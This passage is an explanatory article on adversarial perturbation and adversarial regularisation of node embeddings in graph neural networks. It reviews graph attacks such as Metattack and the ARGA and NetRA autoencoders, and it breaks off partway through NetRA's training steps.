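# Adversarial perturbation of node embeddings in graph representation learning

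## Node embeddings, adversarial examples and the problem of discrete graphs

A graph learning model represents each node of a graph as a short list of numbers, called its embedding. Adversarial perturbation of node embeddings adds a small change to these numbers, chosen to raise the model's error as much as possible. Most researchers do this during training, hoping to make the model less dependent on accidents of the data or more robust to tampering with the graph. The technique combines research on learning vector representations of graphs with research on adversarial examples, which began mainly with images.

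### Graphs and their embeddings

A graph consists of nodes, such as people or articles, and edges that join pairs of nodes, such as friendships or citations. Chen, Li and colleagues observe in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (2020) that most research on attacking graph models assumes the simplest kind of graph, in which edges have no direction or weight, all nodes are of one type, and nothing changes over time. Two matrices fully describe such a graph. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has a row for each node, which holds whatever else is known about it, such as the words in an article.

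In a graph of four papers, citations link papers 1, 2 and 3 to one another and link paper 4 only to paper 3. The rows of the adjacency matrix A are 0 1 1 0, 1 0 1 0, 1 1 0 1 and 0 0 1 0.

A node embedding replaces each row with a few real numbers. *Representation Learning on Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) describes embedding methods as pairs of an encoder, which maps a node to its vector, and a decoder, which recovers some fact about the graph from the vectors, most often how similar two nodes are. A common decoder is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If the four papers get the vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), the dot product of papers 1 and 2 is 0.74, that of papers 3 and 4 is 0.51, and that of papers 1 and 4 is 0.18. Counting every value above 0.4 as an edge recovers the original graph. Real embeddings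 have more dimensions, though far fewer than the graph has nodes, and they serve as input for tasks such as node classification (guessing a paper's topic) and link prediction (guessing which unobserved edges exist).

### Two kinds of encoder

The simplest encoder is a lookup table that stores one vector per node. The vectors are model parameters, which training adjusts directly. DeepWalk, which Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena introduced in *DeepWalk* (2014), works this way. It takes many short random walks through the graph, treats each walk as a sentence whose words are nodes, and fits the table with a method from language modelling, so that nodes with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. *Statistical learning for change point and anomaly detection in graphs* (2020) lists the drawbacks of lookup tables: nodes share no parameters, nodes absent during training have no vectors, and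 the vectors reflect only the edges, not node features.

Graph neural networks compute a node's vector from its features and its surroundings instead. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each layer follows one formula:

H(l+1) = σ( Â · H(l) · W(l) )

H(l) is a table with one row per node, the node's latent representation at layer l, and H(0) is the feature matrix X. W(l) is a matrix of trainable weights. The activation function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Â is a normalised adjacency matrix. It is built by linking every node to itself, counting each node's links, and dividing the entry for any two linked nodes by the square root of the product of their counts. In the four-paper graph the counts are 3, 3, 4 and 2, so paper 4's row of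 Â · H is half its own old vector plus about 0.35 (1/√8) times paper 3's. The layer multiplies this by W and applies σ.

Kipf and Welling's usual model stacks two such layers and ends in a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. After two rounds of averaging, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it. Paper 4 has only one link, but deleting the link between papers 1 and 2 would still change paper 4's prediction, because it would change the weights paper 3 uses to average its neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, consider this dependence both the strength and the weakness of graph convolution. It allows an attacker to change a node's prediction without touching that node's features or edges.

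The noise also perturbs different parts of the two encoders. In DeepWalk, it perturbs a parameter, which the next training step can update directly. In a GCN, it perturbs a hidden layer H, which the network recomputes from A and X on every pass, so training can respond only by changing the weights.

### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient step

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. It attributes the problem to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n input entries, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting each entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε·m·n. With thousands of entries, shifts too small to see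 can therefore change the sum by a large amount. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, shifts of 0.25 raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%.

The usual remedy is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its objective as a min-max problem:

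min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. E is the average over the data, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all vectors no longer than a noise budget ε. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the worst permitted change to each input. The outer minimisation is training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low under that attack. If training drove this quantity close to zero, no perturbation in S could fool the model, but one outside S still might.

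Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. Adding a small vector n raises the loss by roughly the dot product of g and n, and among all vectors of length ε the one parallel to g makes that product largest:

n = ε · g / ‖g‖

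where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a budget of 0.5 gives n = (0.3, 0.4) and a predicted rise in loss of 2.5. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each entry separately, which leads to ε times the sign of each entry of g, the "fast gradient sign method". The version above limits total length, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records the name "Fast Gradient L2" for it.

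Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, so the step is fast. But it gives only a crude estimate of the worst case, so a model that withstands it may not have been tested against the worst vector in S. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves the result back into S if it leaves. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against this stronger attack, and their best one for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, classified only 46% of the images correctly under it.

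Random noise is weaker still, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to g and so barely changes the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two maxout networks with random noise of the same maximum size as the fast-gradient perturbations, and these networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of fast-gradient examples. A network trained on fast-gradient examples misclassified 17.9%.

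### Why the step fails on edges

All of this assumes that an input can change slightly, but each entry of A must be 0 or 1. Suppose the gradient indicates that a link between papers 1 and 4 would raise the loss. The fast step would change that entry from 0 to perhaps 0.05, but one paper cannot partly cite another. The step would also change nearly every other entry, which, as Zügner and Günnemann point out, turns a sparse graph into a dense matrix of fractions.

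The alternative is to search through whole edge changes, but there are too many to try them all. A citation network of 2,708 papers has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, so an attacker who may add or delete five edges has about 5.5 × 10³⁰ sets to choose from. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two further difficulties. The nodes are not independent of one another, and it is hard to measure whether a change to a graph is noticeable, whereas people can judge a change to an image by looking at it.

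Text is also discrete, so a word cannot be changed by a small amount. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore applies the fast gradient step to word embeddings. On a benchmark of film reviews, the baseline had an error rate of 7.39%. Virtual adversarial training, a variant that penalises any change in the model's output and so needs no labels, reduced this to 5.91%. Every adversarial method tested beat its counterpart with random noise.

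They also normalised the embeddings, because a model can otherwise make noise of fixed length negligible by making its embeddings very long. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same problem in hidden layers, where networks whose activations had no upper limit made them very large. A noise budget therefore means little without the scale of the vectors it applies to, for graphs as much as for text.

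In *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to graphs by computing the worst-case noise on node embeddings. This makes the gradient step possible again, but it loosens the tie to what an attacker could do, because only some perturbations of an embedding correspond to a different graph. If paper 4's vector shifts from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.9), its dot products with papers 1 and 2 rise to 0.45 and 0.50, and by the 0.4 rule the paper gains two citations. If the vector shifts only to (0.2, 0.9), no edge changes. Miyato and colleagues noted that in text, a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. They therefore described their method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" and offered it purely as regularisation, a way to keep a model from fitting its training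 data too closely.

### What "adversarial" and "robust" mean

The word "adversarial" also describes training in which two networks compete, which is unrelated to worst-case noise. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces samples and trains to fool another, the discriminator, which learns to tell them from real data. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) applies adversarial training to embeddings. Its model is an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce the input. In each round of training, the encoder and decoder first reduce the reconstruction error. The discriminator then learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from samples of a chosen distribution, the prior, and the encoder adjusts to fool it. After training, the distribution of the vectors should match the prior, which is often Gaussian.

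This is adversarial regularisation, which shapes the overall distribution of embeddings. It involves no noise budget and no search for the most damaging change to any particular vector, and its objective does not directly require a node's prediction to stay the same when its vector changes slightly. Adversarial training in the other sense imposes that requirement around each training point but does not constrain the overall distribution. Dai and colleagues distinguish the two by calling the GAN-based methods "global" and their own "local".

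The terms are still easy to confuse. Both methods solve a min-max problem, and Ian Goodfellow co-authored the 2014 paper on adversarial examples and the papers on adversarial autoencoders and word embeddings. Dai and colleagues use "adversarial learning" to mean training against a discriminator, while Chen and colleagues use "graph adversarial learning" to mean the study of attacks on graph models and defences against them.

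"Robust" is equally ambiguous. Dai and colleagues begin by criticizing earlier embedding methods for neglecting noise in real networks and overfitting. In this sense, a model is robust if it predicts well on ordinary data, which has some missing and mistaken edges, and link prediction or node classification on an unaltered graph is a fair test. In security research, a robust model keeps its accuracy when somebody deliberately alters the data, which only an attack can test.

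Adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean data and robustness to attack by very different amounts. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a large maxout network adversarially, its error on clean digits fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Its error on fast-gradient examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary maxout network. The size of the first improvement did not indicate the size of the second, and gains on clean graphs are likewise weak evidence of robustness to attack.

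### The attacks and datasets used as tests

Jin and colleagues classify attacks by when they change the graph. Evasion attacks change it after training, when the model's weights are fixed, while poisoning attacks change it before training, so that the model learns from corrupted data.

- **Nettack**, from Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, tries to make a model misclassify one chosen node. It changes a limited number of edges and features, sometimes only at other nodes, and rejects changes that would visibly distort the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, two links and so on).
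- **Metattack**, the method of Zügner and Günnemann, poisons the graph to lower accuracy across all nodes. It differentiates through the entire training run of a stand-in model to score every possible edge change, then makes the highest-scoring change, one edge at a time. The poisoned graphs could push a GCN below a simple baseline that ignores edges altogether.
- **Edge PGD**, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, temporarily lets each possible edge change take any value between 0 and 1 and runs projected gradient descent on those values. It then reads them as probabilities, draws several ordinary graphs at random, and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

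Metattack and edge PGD both use gradients on the graph despite the obstacle described above. They use the gradient to estimate which edges matter, but their final changes add or remove whole edges. Unlike an adaptive attack, neither is designed to defeat a particular defence.

The graphs under attack are mostly citation networks. Kipf and Welling give these figures for the three standard ones:

| Dataset | Papers | Citation links | Topics | Features per paper |
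|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 |

The features are based on the words in each paper. Kipf and Welling train the model on the topics of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all for Cora, and test it on 1,000 papers, so one percentage point of accuracy is ten papers. Attack budgets are usually a share of the existing edges. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020), for example, tests a defence against Metattack and edge PGD with budgets of 1% to 10%, which on Cora would be 54 to 543 edges.

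## ARGA: a graph autoencoder trained to match a fixed prior

Researchers applied adversarial regularisation to graphs two years before they tried worst-case noise on node embeddings. The best-known example is the adversarially regularised graph autoencoder (ARGA) of 2018, which trains a graph convolutional network until its embeddings resemble random draws from a Gaussian distribution. Its developers call the result a "robust embedding", but they tested it only on ordinary citation graphs.

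### The forerunner: Adversarial Network Embedding

*Adversarial Network Embedding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2017) starts from DeepWalk, which stores its embeddings in a lookup table. Training against a discriminator normally requires a generator, a network that computes vectors, so the paper replaces the table with a one-layer network G. For each node, G takes a row of scores and outputs an embedding of 128 numbers. Each score measures how often short random walks from that node reach another node, relative to how often walks reach that other node in general.

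Training alternates between two phases. In the first, G learns to produce vectors that predict which nodes occur nearby on random walks, much as in DeepWalk. The second phase works as in an adversarial autoencoder. A discriminator D learns to output values near 1 for vectors from the prior and near 0 for vectors from G, while G learns to produce vectors for which D outputs values near 1. The prior was uniform, with every entry between −1 and 1. A Gaussian prior gave almost the same accuracy on Cora.

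On Cora, the discriminator helped most when few papers were labeled. With 10% of the papers labeled by topic, a classifier using the embeddings reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 66.3% using embeddings from the same network without a discriminator. With 90% labeled, the gap was 3.6 points. On Wiki, a network of linked web pages, the gap grew with more labels, from 1.4 points to 3.5. Dai and colleagues also added a discriminator to a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover clean inputs from randomly corrupted ones, but this raised accuracy by only about a point on Citeseer and less on Cora. They suggest that the denoising had already made the representations stable, which would mean that random corruption and a discriminator have partly the same effect.

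### Graph autoencoders

Adversarial Network Embedding used only the links of a graph. ARGA also uses node features, because it builds on the graph autoencoder (GAE) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*. The encoder is a two-layer GCN with no activation function after the second layer:

Z = Â · ReLU(Â · X · W(0)) · W(1)

Z has one row per node, which holds the node's embedding (16 numbers in their experiments). The decoder has no weights of its own:

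P = sigmoid(Z · Zᵀ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each entry of Z · Zᵀ is the dot product of two nodes' vectors, and the sigmoid turns it into a link probability. In the four-paper graph, the dot product of 0.74 between papers 1 and 2 becomes a probability of 0.68. Papers 1 and 4 have no link, yet their dot product of 0.18 gives a probability of 0.54. To bring that below one half, training must make the dot product negative by turning the two vectors more than 90 degrees apart.

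The loss is −log P for each linked pair and −log(1 − P) for each unlinked pair. Only about one pair in 675 is linked in Cora, so a model could get a low loss by predicting no links. Kipf and Welling prevent this by giving linked pairs more weight.

In the variational graph autoencoder (VGAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of a node's vector, and the model draws the embedding at random from the corresponding Gaussian. The loss also includes a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far this Gaussian lies from the prior, a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single entry it equals

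KL = ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1.

The VGAE pulls each node's distribution towards a Gaussian prior separately. A discriminator instead compares the prior with the embeddings of all nodes taken together, a difference that *Learning on Attribute-Missing Graphs* (2020) also points out. Individual nodes can then stay far from the centre, as long as the embeddings as a whole match the prior. The discriminator also needs only samples from the prior. *Change Detection in Graph Streams by Learning Graph Embeddings on Constant-Curvature Manifolds* (2018) counts this as an advantage over variational autoencoders, which need the prior's exact formula.

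### How ARGA trains

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Graph Autoencoder for Graph Embedding*, attached a discriminator to both models. ARGA extends the plain autoencoder and ARVGA the variational one. The discriminator is a small network with hidden layers of 16 and 64 units and a single output between 0 and 1. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The encoder computes Z from A and X.
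2. The algorithm picks m rows of Z at random and draws m vectors from a standard Gaussian.
3. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises the average of log D(a) + log(1 − D(z)), where a is a Gaussian draw and z an embedding. Steps 2 and 3 run K times.
4. The autoencoder takes one gradient step to reduce its reconstruction loss and to raise the discriminator's output on the embeddings.

The paper's algorithm gives only the autoencoder's loss for step 4, but in the text the encoder is also trained to confuse the discriminator. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) writes the objective as the reconstruction loss plus α times the adversarial loss, where α balances the two.

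A one-dimensional example shows how the discriminator moves the embeddings. Let p(z) be the density of the prior at z and q(z) the density of the embeddings. At each z, the discriminator's objective is p · log D + q · log(1 − D). Its derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

Suppose the embeddings form a bell curve as wide as the prior but centred on 3. At z = 3 the prior has a density of about 0.0044 and the embeddings about 0.4, so the best possible discriminator outputs 0.0044 / 0.4044, or about 0.011. At z = 1.5 the densities are equal and it outputs 0.5. At z = 1 it outputs 0.82. The output rises steadily as z falls, so the encoder can raise it by shifting the embeddings towards zero. Once the two densities are equal everywhere, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and no longer pushes the embeddings in any direction.

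The strength of that pressure depends on the encoder's loss. In the objective of Pan and colleagues, the encoder minimises log(1 − D), which barely changes when D is close to 0. In Adversarial Network Embedding, G maximises log D, which changes quickly there. At z = 3 in the example, the pressure from the second loss is about 90 times as strong. Both losses have the same goal, but the first gives little correction to embeddings far from the prior, which need the most correction.

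### Link prediction and clustering

For link prediction, Pan and colleagues used 85% of the links for training, 5% for tuning and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over 10 runs. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a true link receives a higher score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. For clustering, they ran K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby vectors, on the embeddings and compared the groups with the papers' topics. The PubMed clustering results come from an extended version of the work, *Learning Graph Embedding with Adversarial Training Methods* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2019).

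| Model | Cora, AUC (%) | Citeseer, AUC (%) | PubMed, AUC (%) | Cora, clustering accuracy | Citeseer, clustering accuracy | PubMed, clustering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 91.0 | 89.5 | 96.4 | 0.596 | 0.408 | 0.672 |
| VGAE | 91.4 | 90.8 | 94.4 | 0.609 | 0.344 | 0.630 |
| ARGA | 92.4 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 0.640 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| ARVGA | 92.4 | 92.4 | 96.5 | 0.638 | 0.544 | 0.690 |

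In link prediction, ARGA beat the plain autoencoder by 1.4 points on Cora, 2.4 on Citeseer and 0.4 on PubMed. Its largest gain was in clustering on Citeseer, from 0.408 to 0.573. But K-means scored 0.540 there using only the words in the papers, so the plain autoencoder in this comparison did much worse than a method that ignores the graph. On PubMed, ARGA clustered slightly worse than the plain autoencoder.

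The baselines may well have been too weak. The GAE and VGAE link prediction scores match Kipf and Welling's exactly, including the error margins, so Pan and colleagues probably copied them. Kipf and Welling trained for 200 iterations on every dataset, while ARGA was trained for 2,000 on PubMed. Huang, Pei and colleagues (2021) trained plain autoencoders themselves in *On Generalization of Graph Autoencoders with Adversarial Training* and scored 96.8 on PubMed link prediction, the same as ARGA. Their plain autoencoder also reached a clustering accuracy of 0.518 on Citeseer, which would cut ARGA's lead there by two thirds.

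A more recent replication supports this. *To Share or Not to Share* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2025) tested ten kinds of variational graph autoencoder, including ARVGA, to find out whether the encoders for μ and σ should share weights (sharing did no harm). Averaged over 100 random splits of the links, the ordinary VGAE's score on PubMed was 96.27, well above the 94.4 listed for it in ARGA's table. Its Citeseer score had a standard deviation of 1.34 points across runs, which is larger than ARGA's reported lead of 1.1 points. If the copied baselines came from different splits, chance could explain a lead of that size.

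The problem extends beyond ARGA. In *Reconsidering the Performance of GAE in Link Prediction*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that outdated baselines may exaggerate the benefits of new link predictors. They found that a carefully tuned plain autoencoder matched recent, more complex models. Among other changes, they gave nodes learnable input vectors that start out at right angles to one another. With these inputs and a simplified encoder, the dot product of two embeddings approximates a weighted count of the nodes' common neighbours, which is a good predictor of links. ARGA's discriminator may still help, particularly with clustering, but its published margins are probably too large.

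### Does matching a prior make embeddings robust?

Pan and colleagues argue that an autoencoder without regularisation can learn to copy its input without organising the embedding space, which leads to poor embeddings of sparse, noisy graphs. By "robust" they mean accurate on imperfect real data. They did not attack the model or add bounded perturbations to features, links or embeddings.

Matching a prior does not imply resistance to such changes either. The discriminator receives vectors with no information about which nodes they belong to. If papers 1 and 4 swapped embeddings, the set of vectors would stay the same, and so would the set of discriminator outputs. An encoder could therefore match the Gaussian perfectly even if deleting one link moved a paper's vector from one side of the distribution to the other.

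The prior fixes the scale of the embeddings. A vector of 16 draws from a standard Gaussian has a length of about 4, so noise limited to a length of 0.4 would be at most about a tenth as long as a typical embedding. This would avoid the problem that Miyato and colleagues found in text, where a model can make noise negligible by lengthening its vectors. ARGA would therefore be convenient for testing worst-case noise on embeddings, but the ARGA paper does not include this experiment.

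Later work addresses attacks on graph autoencoders directly. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) targets the VGAE. *RGDM* (2026) proposes a "Robust Graph Autoencoder" whose encoder gradually removes edges it identifies as adversarial. ARGA instead leaves the graph unchanged and constrains the embeddings.

### Training on bounded perturbations instead

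Huang and colleagues applied adversarial training in the worst-case sense to graph autoencoders. They perturb the inputs and penalise any resulting change in the embeddings. If A′ and X′ are the perturbed adjacency and feature matrices, the model minimises

L + λ · KL( P(Z | A′, X′) ‖ P(Z | A, X) )

L is the autoencoder's usual loss, and λ, which they set to 4 for link prediction and clustering, determines how much stability counts.

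They compute X′ with projected gradient descent, limiting either the length of the change to each node's feature vector or the change to each entry separately. In the link prediction tests, the length limit was 0.3 times the length of the feature vector on Cora and Citeseer. On PubMed it was 1 times that length, so the change could be as long as the feature vector itself.

To perturb the links, Huang and colleagues multiply each entry of A by an adjustable weight that starts at 1 for existing links. This can strengthen or weaken a link slightly, but it cannot create one, because any weight times 0 is 0. They left adding and removing links to future work. Using adjustable weights avoids the difficulty of perturbing a discrete graph, but an attacker on a citation network could not change those weights.

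With the limit on length, AUC for the plain autoencoder rose from 90.6 to 93.0 on Cora, from 88.0 to 92.5 on Citeseer and from 96.8 to 97.2 on PubMed, averaged over 30 random splits. Clustering accuracy on Citeseer rose from 0.518 to 0.616. These gains are more credible than ARGA's because Huang and colleagues trained the baselines themselves. But they did not include ARGA, so their results do not show which method is better.

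Performance depended more on the size of the feature perturbation than on that of the link perturbation, and feature perturbations that were too large reduced it. Strengthening the inner attack by raising the number of gradient steps from 2 to 4 slightly lowered the scores, and Huang and colleagues recommend a single step, which is the fast gradient method. This would be surprising for a defence, since Mądry and colleagues used many steps to find more damaging perturbations. It makes sense if the aim is regularisation, because the perturbations then only need to help training.

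They ran no attack on the trained models either. Their closest test was of anomaly detection, for which they corrupted three other graphs by linking every pair of nodes within random groups of 15 and by replacing the features of some nodes with those of very different nodes. Adversarial training raised the AUC for finding the corrupted nodes from 80.2 to 84.9 on Flickr, a social network, and by less than two points on the other two graphs. This corruption was random, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging changes.

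### Is a Gaussian the right prior?

From the start, Kipf and Welling called the Gaussian prior "potentially a poor choice" for a decoder based on dot products, because the decoder pushes embeddings away from zero, where the prior is densest. A link probability of 0.99 requires a dot product of about 4.6, which short vectors cannot produce. An embedding at exactly zero gives a link probability of 0.5 with every other node.

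In *RWR-GAE*, Vaibhav, Huang and Frederking (2019) made a similar objection to ARGA, that a Gaussian might not be the most natural distribution for node embeddings. They dropped the prior and the discriminator and instead trained a graph autoencoder's embeddings to predict which nodes appear nearby on random walks. Clustering accuracy rose to 0.616 on Citeseer, against ARGA's 0.573, and to 0.669 on Cora, against 0.640. Link prediction was about level, at 92.9 against 92.4 on Cora and 96.2 against 96.8 on PubMed. The advantage is therefore mostly in clustering, which would be expected if a single Gaussian blurs the boundaries between topics.

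But ARGA also improved clustering on Cora and Citeseer, despite its Gaussian prior. The prior constrains only the overall distribution of embeddings, so different topics can still occupy different regions. The prior's exact shape also seems to matter little. In their extended study, Pan and colleagues found that Gaussian and uniform priors usually gave very similar clustering results, and that standard ARGA was only slightly better at link prediction with the Gaussian. The main exception was a variant with a GCN decoder, whose link prediction became much worse with a uniform prior. Together with the similar finding for Adversarial Network Embedding, this suggests that the benefit comes mostly from keeping the embeddings within a limited region, and less from making them Gaussian.

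Neither study tried a prior suited to a particular graph, which might help more. For graphs with several categories of node, *Distribution-induced Bidirectional Generative Adversarial Network for Graph Representation Learning* (2019) replaces the standard Gaussian with a prior estimated from the data. *Dynamic Community Detection via Adversarial Temporal Graph Representation Learning* (2022) derives a prior for brain networks from functional modules that neuroscientists have identified.

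The Gaussian prior is still used. *Subgraph Gaussian Embedding Contrast for Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning* (2025) guides embeddings towards it with a KL term instead of a discriminator, and *Navigating the Fragrance space Via Graph Generative Models And Predicting Odors* (2025) uses ARGA itself to generate fragrance molecules. A known prior helps with generation because new samples can start from Gaussian draws. NetRA, from the same year as ARGA, instead trains a second network to produce the distribution that the embeddings should match.

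## NetRA: an autoencoder trained against a learned distribution

NetRA replaces ARGA's fixed prior with a target distribution produced by a trained generator. In *Learning Deep Network Representations with Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) argue that a fixed prior can cause mode collapse, and that the random walks used to train DeepWalk and similar methods cover too little of a graph. They designed NetRA to solve both problems.

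### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is a failure of GANs in which the generator produces only a few distinct outputs, however varied the real data are. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) explain in *Wasserstein GAN* that this happens because, if the discriminator stays fixed while the generator trains, the generator does best by producing only the few points to which the discriminator assigns the highest values.

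Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017) claimed that a fixed prior causes this in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, which introduced ARAE, the text model that NetRA is based on. They generated 100,000 sentences from each of several models, trained a language model on each set, and measured its perplexity on real sentences, which is high if the training sentences lacked variety. The perplexity was 82.2 for ARAE, which learns its target distribution, and 980 for a similar model with a fixed prior. With a Gaussian prior, that kind of model kept repeating the same sentences. But they mention in a footnote that other researchers had succeeded with a spherical prior, so the problem may be the use of a Gaussian rather than the use of a fixed prior.

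This is weak evidence about node embeddings. The text model collapsed when it decoded random draws from the prior, but a node embedding method encodes existing nodes and does not need to decode such draws. For node embeddings, collapse would mean that many different nodes get nearly the same vector, which the rest of the loss discourages. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. Dai and colleagues (2019) found that Adversarial Network Embedding, which has a fixed prior, predicted links poorly, with an AUC of 0.552 on Cora against 0.620 for DeepWalk. They suggested mode collapse and excessive regularisation as possible explanations, but tested neither.

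### How little of a graph random walks sample

Suppose that nodes have d links on average and that the algorithm takes k random walks of length l from each node. About dˡ different walks start at each node, so the share that the algorithm samples is roughly

k / dˡ

With d = 4 and k = 10, the sample covers about 1% of possible walks of length 5 (10 of 1,024) and 0.001% of those of length 10. Yu and colleagues used 10 walks of length 30 per node. On their network of student messages, where the average degree is 14.57, that covers about one in 8 × 10³³ possible walks. They argue that a flexible model will overfit such a sparse sample.

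To support this, they ran DeepWalk on the message network. Its link predictions got worse with longer walks and higher average degree, and better with more walks per node, consistent with the formula. However, they set DeepWalk's context window equal to the walk length, so longer walks also made it treat distant nodes as neighbours. They varied the average degree by deleting highly connected nodes, which changes the graph itself.

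The formula also exaggerates the problem, because DeepWalk learns from pairs of nodes that occur close together rather than from whole walks. The message network has 1,899 nodes and therefore 1.8 million possible pairs. With the window of 10 that Yu and colleagues used in their main experiments, their walks yield about 4.7 million pairs, counting repeats.

Later research examines instead whether the walks reach every node and edge. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) notes that guaranteeing full coverage can require extremely long walks or impractically many of them, and replaces walks with systematic searches. Coverage can greatly affect accuracy. In one test in *Revisiting Random Walks for Learning on Graphs* (2024), a model had to distinguish between graphs using records of random walks on them. When the records left out information about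 neighbouring nodes, the walks had to cover every edge instead of every node, which raised the expected length needed from about 48 steps to 490. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance.

### The autoencoder and the locality loss

NetRA generates random walks with DeepWalk's sampler. Its encoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, so the order of the nodes affects the result. The encoder turns the nodes of a walk into vectors, called codes, which serve as the embeddings. A second LSTM, the decoder, reconstructs the walk from the codes, and the reconstruction loss measures its errors.

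The locality loss keeps linked nodes close together. It sums the squared distances between the codes of linked nodes, weighting each pair. In the four-paper graph, the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) of papers 1 and 2 contribute 0.02, and the vectors (0.6, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) of papers 3 and 4 contribute 0.41. This loss would be zero if every node had the same vector, so the model needs the reconstruction loss to keep nodes distinguishable.

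### The generator and the critic

The generator is a small network that turns Gaussian noise into artificial codes. A critic compares these with the encoder's codes. Unlike ARGA's discriminator, which outputs a probability, the critic outputs a score. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that it is called a critic because it is not trained to classify.

The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Suppose the encoder produces the codes 0 and 1 and the generator produces 2 and 3. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 moves each code by 2. Moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 moves them by 3 and 1, which also averages 2. No other plan has a smaller average, so the distance is 2.

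A neural network cannot easily search through such plans, but an equivalent formula avoids the search:

W = max over f of ( mean of f on the encoder's codes − mean of f on the artificial codes )

The function f can be any function whose slope stays between −1 and 1. In the example, f(x) = −x gives −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2, the same answer. The critic serves as f and is trained to maximise the difference in brackets.

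If the artificial codes were 5 and 6, the distance would be 5. A perfect discriminator would separate the two sets completely in both cases, so its output would not reflect how far apart they are. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with two parallel lines of points. The Wasserstein distance equals the gap between the lines, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which an ordinary GAN approximately minimises, is log 2 for any nonzero gap. An ideal critic therefore still provides a useful gradient when the two sets are far apart, whereas ARGA's loss provides almost none.

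NetRA's critic only approximates the Wasserstein distance. NetRA limits the critic's slope by clipping every weight to a fixed range after each update, as Arjovsky and colleagues did. They called this "a clearly terrible way" to impose the limit, because a wide range slows the critic's training and a narrow one can make gradients vanish. Clipping also sets the slope limit to an unknown value instead of 1, so the critic's estimate is at best proportional to the true distance.

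The critic does not guarantee variety either. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that mode collapse is impossible if the critic reaches its optimum before each generator update, but NetRA trains its critic for only a fixed number of steps between updates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the Wasserstein objective does not remove mode collapse.

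### The joint loss and the order of updates

The full loss is

L = reconstruction loss + λ₁ · locality loss + λ₂ · W

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder take a gradient step on a batch of walks.
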